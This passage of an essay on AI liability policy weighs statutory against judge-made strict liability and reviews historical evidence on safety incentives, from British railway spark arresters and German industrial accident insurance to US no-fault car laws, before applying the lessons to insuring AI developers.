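Under a statute, developers can know what they will owe before anyone is hurt. The EU directive of 2024 gave them about two years' notice and, in line with the model, abolished caps for the losses it covers. But a statute that exempts earlier products gives developers no added reason to make those products safe. Under the directive, a firm might even gain by releasing a system shortly before the new rules apply, at least until the system's first major update.

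Judge-made rules usually apply to conduct before the ruling. That is hard on the defendant, but it gives developers who expect the change a reason to prepare for it now. In the example, a developer with enough assets takes the precaution today if it sees at least an 80 percent chance that courts will hold it strictly liable for the full harm. Few developers could be that sure how judges will treat software, and a ruling nobody expected cannot improve the precautions firms took before it.

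Judges also have to wait for a case. Road accidents gave French courts plenty of cases, yet *Jand'heur* still took almost five years. Rare disasters take much longer to produce a ruling. If twenty developers each run the system in the example, the first €100 million accident will happen after about five years on average, with a 13 percent chance of none in ten years. The lawsuit would then take several more years. Case law therefore develops faster for small, frequent harms, like false statements in AI search, than for the rare accidents that do the most damage.

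A legislature can also reverse the judges, as France's did in 1922 for fires that spread. A developer that expects to win a similar exception will give less weight to the judges' rule. Statutes are no safer from lobbying, as Germany's lenient 1871 rule for mines shows.

Legislatures can cap damages as part of a bargain, as Germany did for cars in 1909. French judges left damages unlimited, which gives a firm with large assets a stronger reason to be careful. The difference matters less for a small firm, since bankruptcy limits what it pays anyway.

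### Records and the reasons not to look

Rules of evidence affect what a firm does before an accident. A German manufacturer that must disprove fault has a reason to test its product and keep the results. The EU directive's presumption about missing logs gives a firm a similar reason, but the Chinese rule on withheld records does not. A legislature can require logs from every developer, whereas a judge can only hold their absence against the firm being sued.

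In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) calls tort liability (the common law term for liability outside contract) partly "perverse" as a way to govern the most advanced AI. He finds this especially disturbing because society depends on the developers to discover the risks.

The EU Product Liability Directive can discourage developers from looking for flaws, because it gives them a defence for undiscoverable defects. A developer that finds a new kind of flaw and publishes it may lose that defence, and so may its competitors, while a developer that never looks keeps the defence until someone else finds the flaw.

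French liability for things discourages investigation less, because a hidden defect does not excuse the custodian. He pays whether he investigated or not, so investigating can only help him prevent accidents. Fault liability discourages investigation most, because a document showing that the firm knew of a danger is often the victim's best evidence.

### The case for courts

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that general rules on fraud, contracts and harm can already deal with AI. New machines, such as the printing press, the elevator and ChatGPT, have repeatedly caused wonder, then fear, then legislation. In his view, legislators cannot know enough about a technology that is still changing, and large companies are well placed to influence the rules. Statutes become outdated because they are slow to change. Courts decide one dispute at a time and can correct themselves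 as they learn.

European accident law gives him some support. The early German statutes left out steamships and airships, while French judges applied one sentence of the Civil Code to boilers, lorries and footballs.

But Dickinson is writing about American common law, and his main target is regulation aimed at particular technologies. In a civil law country, what courts can do depends on the code. German judges cannot introduce strict liability without a statute, so leaving AI to them means keeping fault liability, with the burden of proof reversed where judges think it fair. French judges have more room, but they needed 45 years to settle who the custodian was. During those years, a developer deciding how much to spend on safety would have had little guidance.

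### The case for statute

Weil wants liability to be the main way of controlling advanced AI, but he does not want to leave it to judges. In his view, companies respond to the liability they expect, and litigation may be too slow to create that expectation. He wants legislatures to impose strict liability and require insurance coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A company could deploy a system only if it persuaded an insurer that the system was safe enough or raised the money to cover the risk itself.

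He prefers strict liability partly because a fault rule requires only established precautions. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so he wants developers to profit from finding better methods. In the model, a strictly liable firm gains from any precaution that costs less than the damages it prevents, whether or not a judge knows about it. This is a strong argument for applying strict liability to AI, provided the firm has enough assets or insurance to pay.

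Bertolini also wants a statute, but mainly for other reasons. He thinks uncertain liability discourages both developers and customers. He found evidence that safety regulation and concern for reputation increased spending on safety in advance, but none that product liability did. His case for strict liability rests on compensation and lower litigation costs, and would hold even if Weil were wrong about incentives.

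*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that both fault and strict liability fit AI poorly because AI is opaque and adaptive and involves many firms. This criticism applies more to fault, because strict liability does not require a court to know why a model failed. But under either rule, a victim still has to show which system harmed her.

### Combining liability with regulation

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, favour combining liability with regulation. As Weil summarises their position, liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation is in place, because it cannot deal adequately with very large harms and strict liability might hinder innovation. They suggest the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a possible model. The Act limited nuclear operators' liability and required them to insure up to the limit, while regulators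 set safety rules.

A cap does less harm in such a system, because the regulator can order the €0.4 million precaution. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but that nobody could write equivalent rules for advanced AI. He is probably right about the model's own behaviour, but less convincing about how developers test and run it, because a regulator could require the ordinary precautions that Anthropic listed after the 2026 break-ins.

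Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether firms can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers know most about their own systems, which favours liability. Two of the other factors may favour regulation, since the harm from a large AI accident could exceed any developer's assets and victims may never learn which system was responsible.

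A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. A regulator can require the precautions it knows about, even from a firm that could never pay for a disaster. The threat of damages gives the developer a reason to look for precautions the regulator has not thought of, but that incentive is limited by what its assets and insurance can cover.

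## What happened to safety when liability rules changed

The economists' model predicts that firms will take more or less care depending on the liability rule. Testing this requires counts of accidents or safety devices from before and after a rule changed, or from places with different rules. Such counts are rare, and nobody seems to have assembled them for continental railways, so the best evidence on sparks comes from Britain, a common law country whose railways were usually liable only for negligence.

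### British railways and the spark arrester

A spark arrester is a wire mesh in or over a steam engine's chimney that holds back cinders. It also weakens the draught, so the engine may burn more coal or pull less. For *Railway Sparks*, Wilde (2019) searched law reports, newspapers, engineering journals and archives for lawsuits over fires, from the 1830s to the end of steam in 1968. He found that the lawsuits mostly had not pushed companies towards better equipment.

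Some companies already knew how to use spark arresters by 1836, when a House of Lords committee heard that the Liverpool and Manchester Railway had fitted them to its engines with some success. The railway carried cotton in open wagons under tarred covers, and its engines had more than once set fire to the goods they were pulling. The committee thought no device good enough to make compulsory. It proposed that Parliament make railways pay for fire damage through "a short and unexpensive process", so that the companies would look for a better device, but Parliament did not act.

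The nearest thing to a measurement comes from an 1892 trial over burnt corn stacks in Shropshire. An estimate given there was that 66 percent of British locomotives had no spark arrester. The London and North Western Railway had fitted them to 24 of its 2,621 engines, all dock shunting engines on which special regulations required them. The chief engineer of the defendant, the Great Western Railway, swore that arresters would add only £300 to an annual locomotive budget of £1.3 million, though that figure apparently left out extra fuel and maintenance. He and other engineers told the court that arresters did more harm than good, and the jury took ten minutes to find for the company.

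The railways did fit other equipment that reduced sparks, but they bought it to save fuel. The brick arch, a structure inside the firebox, let engines burn coal instead of coke, and its inventor estimated that it saved one company £50,000. A new type of blast pipe evened out the draught. Both also reduced the cinders that engines threw out, and the companies then cited them in court as proof of care.

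The fault rule also discouraged some precautions. In 1877 a company lost a case in which a farmer's experts described a spark arrester so battered that they could shake hands through a gap in it. Wilde suggests that the company might have done better with no arrester, because fitting one implied that the engine needed it. In an 1893 case the House of Lords accepted that an engine with the new blast pipe was good enough, although the railway admitted that it had never tried the pipe together with an arrester. The claimants had to prove negligence and could hardly test the combination themselves, so the railway benefited from not having done so.

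One case suggests the opposite. In a 1900 lawsuit, witnesses had seen sparks fly from the first of two engines pulling a train but none from the second, which had a longer smokebox (the chamber below the chimney). The Great Western had experimented with this design for six years and fitted it to a tenth of its engines. The judge told the jury that foreign railways, which had to pay without proof of negligence, had good reason to develop such devices to "protect their own pockets". The farmer who had sued won. A year later another company persuaded a jury that foreign trains were not comparable. But its chief engineer, who had testified in several spark cases, was soon trying out a device of his own, and Wilde thinks the lawsuits may have prompted him.

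The judge's comparison with foreign railways is weaker than it sounds. French expresses with long smokeboxes were reportedly a tenth faster than British ones, and French companies were strictly liable. But the French state also prescribed equipment, so the effect of liability can't be separated from the effect of state rules. American and Australian courts kept the fault rule and still treated an arrester as the minimum a careful railway would fit. The Americans often burned wood, which gives off more sparks, and in both countries a fire could spread for miles over dry land. Because these courts demanded more care than British ones, they got arresters onto engines under the same rule that failed to do so in Britain.

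The main weakness of this evidence is that court cases cover only the fires people sued over, so they don't show how many fires there were. The 66 percent figure is a single estimate from a trial in which one side wanted arresters to look unusual. No series of figures shows whether companies fitted more arresters after losing a case, or after Parliament made railways strictly liable for small crop losses in 1905. By 1951 every new British locomotive had an arrester, but it is hard to credit the law for this because one widely used design also saved labour by keeping ash from piling up in the smokebox.

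### German factories after 1884

The numerical evidence from Germany is much better. In 1884 Germany replaced factory owners' liability to their workers with compulsory insurance. Each industry formed one or more insurance associations, which paid for accidents at work and charged their member firms. In return, workers could no longer sue. The system began with nearly three million workers and covered 9.2 million by 1914.

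It compensated victims well but disappointed those who had hoped for safer factories. In 1914 there were 9.7 accidents per thousand insured workers, more than double the rate when it began. The death rate fell slowly, and serious nonfatal injuries fell by about half from the mid-1890s. Minor accidents rose, perhaps partly because firms reported more of them.

Guinnane and Streb (2012), in *Incentives that Saved Lives*, blame the way the associations charged their members. Each association sorted plants into risk classes and charged each firm according to its wages and its class, regardless of its own accident record. If a firm's share is 10 percent, an accident that costs the association 1,000 marks costs the firm 100 marks, and the other members pay the remaining 900.

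In their model, a firm spends *v(e)* to reduce expected accident costs per worker by *e*. A strictly liable firm improves safety until *v′(e)* = 1, the point at which spending another mark saves just one mark. If *n* similar firms share accident costs equally, each stops at *v′(e)* = 1/*n*. With fifty firms in a class, a firm spends another mark on safety only if that reduces accident costs by at least fifty marks.

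Other features made this worse. An association's list of rates, called a tariff, ran for several years, so a firm that improved its safety got no reward until the next tariff. The regulator, the Imperial Insurance Office, also insisted that associations base their rates on all accidents since the system began. The iron and steel industry had 5.8 serious accidents per thousand workers before 1909 and 4.7 in 1910, but firms still paid for the older, more dangerous machines. The law allowed associations to charge a careless firm more than others in its class, but few did. One board explained that discounts for safe firms would bring a flood of applications and leave everyone dissatisfied.

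One way for the associations to do better was to create more risk classes, which tied each firm's bill more closely to its own risk. In the 1880s they averaged fewer than seven classes, and one association put gun drillers in the same class as smelters of metals other than iron, although the drillers' risk was more than twice as high. Under pressure from the regulator, that association went from seven classes to 33 in 1910.

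They could also write safety rules and pay inspectors to enforce them. Many of the rules concerned simple things, such as gear covers. In 1890 the regulator reported 731 cases in which gears had caught a worker, and most of those gears had no cover. Massachusetts had required factories to guard belts and gears since 1877, according to Chelius's *The Control of Industrial Accidents*.

Guinnane and Streb compared the 68 associations year by year from 1885 to 1914, allowing for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry at once. An association with many accidents might respond by creating classes or hiring inspectors, which would make those measures look useless or even harmful. To correct for this, they predicted each association's policy from figures for its previous tariff period, such as the number of old accidents it was still paying for.

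| Change in an association's policy | Deaths | Serious injuries | Effect without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent more risk classes | 7.9 percent fewer | 12.2 percent fewer | None that is statistically clear |
| 10 percent more spending on inspection | 1.5 percent fewer | 1.8 percent fewer | Fewer deaths and serious injuries |

The estimated effect of better pricing is far larger than that of inspection, but it is also less reliable. The large estimates appear only after the correction, and Guinnane and Streb concede that their method of predicting the number of classes is probably weak. The method also assumes that past accidents affect present ones only through policy, which is doubtful if a factory keeps the same machines for twenty years.

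The average number of classes rose nearly fourfold over the period. If the estimate held for a change of that size, deaths would have fallen by about two thirds, but they fell far less. Other changes may have pushed deaths up, and Guinnane and Streb warn against stretching the estimate so far. The effect of inspection is smaller, but it appears with and without the correction. The figures therefore do not show how much of the fall in serious accidents was due to insurance and how much to inspection. The published version, *Incentives That (Could Have) Saved Lives* (2015), concludes only that accidents would have fallen earlier if the associations had used both tools more consistently.

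The study also cannot show whether factories were safer under liability than under insurance, because its figures begin in 1885. The change may have weakened firms' incentive to prevent accidents. Private insurers had previously based premiums partly on a firm's own accident record. One of them paid more than 500 marks per accident in 1882, while one of the new associations spent about 182 marks per accident in 1886, though the accidents may not have been comparable.

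In the United States, the same kind of reform made accidents more expensive for employers, because many injured workers had received little or nothing before. So the effect of a new statute on safety depends partly on how much firms had to pay under the old rule. The French Act of 1898 belongs in this comparison, but there seems to be no study of its effect on accidents.

Fishback (2005), in *The Irony of Reform*, examined whether large American employers undermined workplace safety laws, including state spending on enforcement, between 1869 and 1930. He found that the answer varied by industry.

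### Drivers who pay less

Road traffic gives economists far more accidents to study. From 1970 several American states adopted no-fault laws, under which injured people claim mainly from their own insurer and can sue the other driver only in limited circumstances. Many states also made insurance compulsory. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) compares the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. It estimates that no-fault limits on liability raised road deaths by around 6 percent, and that wider insurance coverage also raised them.

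A driver who expects to pay less for a crash may drive faster, drink before driving or drive more. States do not adopt no-fault limits at random, so Cohen and Dehejia used a statistical technique that tries to separate a law's effect from the circumstances that led to it. Their estimate depends on how well that separation works, and it is not very stable. *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, a summary by their publisher, NBER, puts the increase in traffic fatalities from no-fault limits at about 10 percent.

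Even the lower figure is striking, since a driver already has a strong reason to avoid a crash that might kill him. An AI developer does not face the physical danger its system may pose to others, so the threat of damages could matter more to it. But a developer has a reputation to lose and will probably think harder about a lawsuit than a motorist does, so the percentage cannot be applied to AI.

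The result does not apply to the French Act of 1985 either, although people often call both systems no-fault. The American laws reduced what drivers might owe, while the French act took away drivers' defences.

*On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, found higher road death rates in states that had raised the minimum amount of insurance drivers must buy. This fits Shavell's warning that insurance reduces care when insurers cannot observe how carefully their customers behave. The finding is a correlation, though, and states may have raised their minimums for reasons connected with their accidents.

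A broader American study found the opposite. Rubin and Shepherd examined state reforms of accident law between 1981 and 2000 and associated them with an estimated 24,000 fewer accidental deaths. Reforms that reduce liability should make injurers less careful, and on the roads they apparently did. One possible explanation for the lower number of deaths is that liability also raises the price of life-saving goods and services, such as medical care, so people buy less of them. The Chinese judges feared this effect when they chose fault for chatbots. However, the estimate covers many kinds of accidental death, and the states that passed reforms may have been growing safer anyway.

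Reforms also tend to come in bundles, which makes the effect of any single rule hard to measure. In 2003 China made motorists automatically responsible for accidents with pedestrians, but the same law set safety standards, made insurance compulsory, introduced penalty points and banned drink-driving. Nobody could tell from a later fall in deaths how much was due to the liability rule.

### Manufacturers, AI developers and their insurers

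An AI developer resembles a manufacturer more than a motorist, but the evidence on manufacturers is thinner, and Bertolini found no evidence that product liability raises spending on safety. Viscusi (2018) is concerned that liability may do harm. In *The Fatal Failure of the Regulatory State*, he describes a decline in American carmakers' formal risk analyses, in a discussion that starts with the Ford Pinto, a car notorious for catching fire when struck from behind, and he wants a legal environment that supports such analyses. If companies stop writing down risks because a jury may read about them, liability has left them less informed in a way that a count of safety devices would not show.

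No study appears to have measured whether the threat of liability or the prices insurers charge have changed how AI firms test or run their systems. The German associations are still a useful guide to what could go wrong with AI insurance, because they also had to charge firms for dangers that were changing quickly.

An insurer with few claims to go on will be tempted to put all developers of AI agents into one class. A developer that spent heavily on containment would then pay the same premium as one that did not, as safe and unsafe plants did in the 1880s. Old claims would also mislead the insurer, because a developer may replace its model several times in the period that a German tariff lasted, and last year's accidents may be a poor guide to the risks of the system it sells now. Without old claims, though, the insurer would have almost nothing on which to base a price.

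Much depends on who runs the insurer. The German boards consisted of the firms they were supposed to charge, and larger firms had more votes. The boards avoided surcharges that would annoy members, and one rated steam-roller operators, who had little influence, at 50, though their accident record later justified a rating of about 15. A pool owned by the largest AI developers could easily treat a small competitor the same way. A separate company risking its own money would have less reason to, as long as it could tell careful developers from careless ones.

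Inspection might be the more dependable tool for AI too. Just as an inspector could see whether a gear had a cover, an insurer can see whether an agent has access to the open internet. The German results suggest that such simple checks saved some lives, even though the fines were tiny. In 1913 they came to 51 marks per million marks of wages, so the inspectors must have relied on something other than the size of the penalty.

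### Judges or legislators

No study seems to compare how safely people ran the same machine under a judge-made rule and under a statute. Such a study could be possible for German railways before 1871, when Prussian railways were strictly liable by statute and courts in several other German states reached similar results without one. However, the surviving comparison covers track length, not fires.

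British steam engines offer another chance to compare safety under different liability rules. Parliament gave road engines no protection, and judges held their owners strictly liable for fires, without any limit. Railways were liable only for negligence, except for small crop losses after 1905. With enough records, a historian could count the fires each kind of engine caused and the spark arresters each kind carried. The comparison would be imperfect because a small engine on a farm road and an express locomotive throw out very different amounts of sparks.

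The evidence so far is more useful for judging how a rule's content affects safety than whether it matters who made the rule. British judges left most of the loss with farmers, and most engines had no spark arrester. The German statute made firms pay but spread the bill so widely that a single firm gained little from being careful. The Liverpool company, which lost its own customers' cotton, fitted arresters without any rule about farmers' fields.

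Judges and legislators also came under pressure from the same companies. In 1846 a British court was ready to presume negligence when an engine started a fire. The railways then brought their best engineers to one trial after another, and by 1895 the Court of Appeal had accepted that a careful company need not use the most effective device. Farmers turned to Parliament with a bill that would have made railways liable without limit. A committee whose leading members included the chairman of the Great Northern Railway added a £100 cap, which became law in 1905, and a seven-day deadline for claims.
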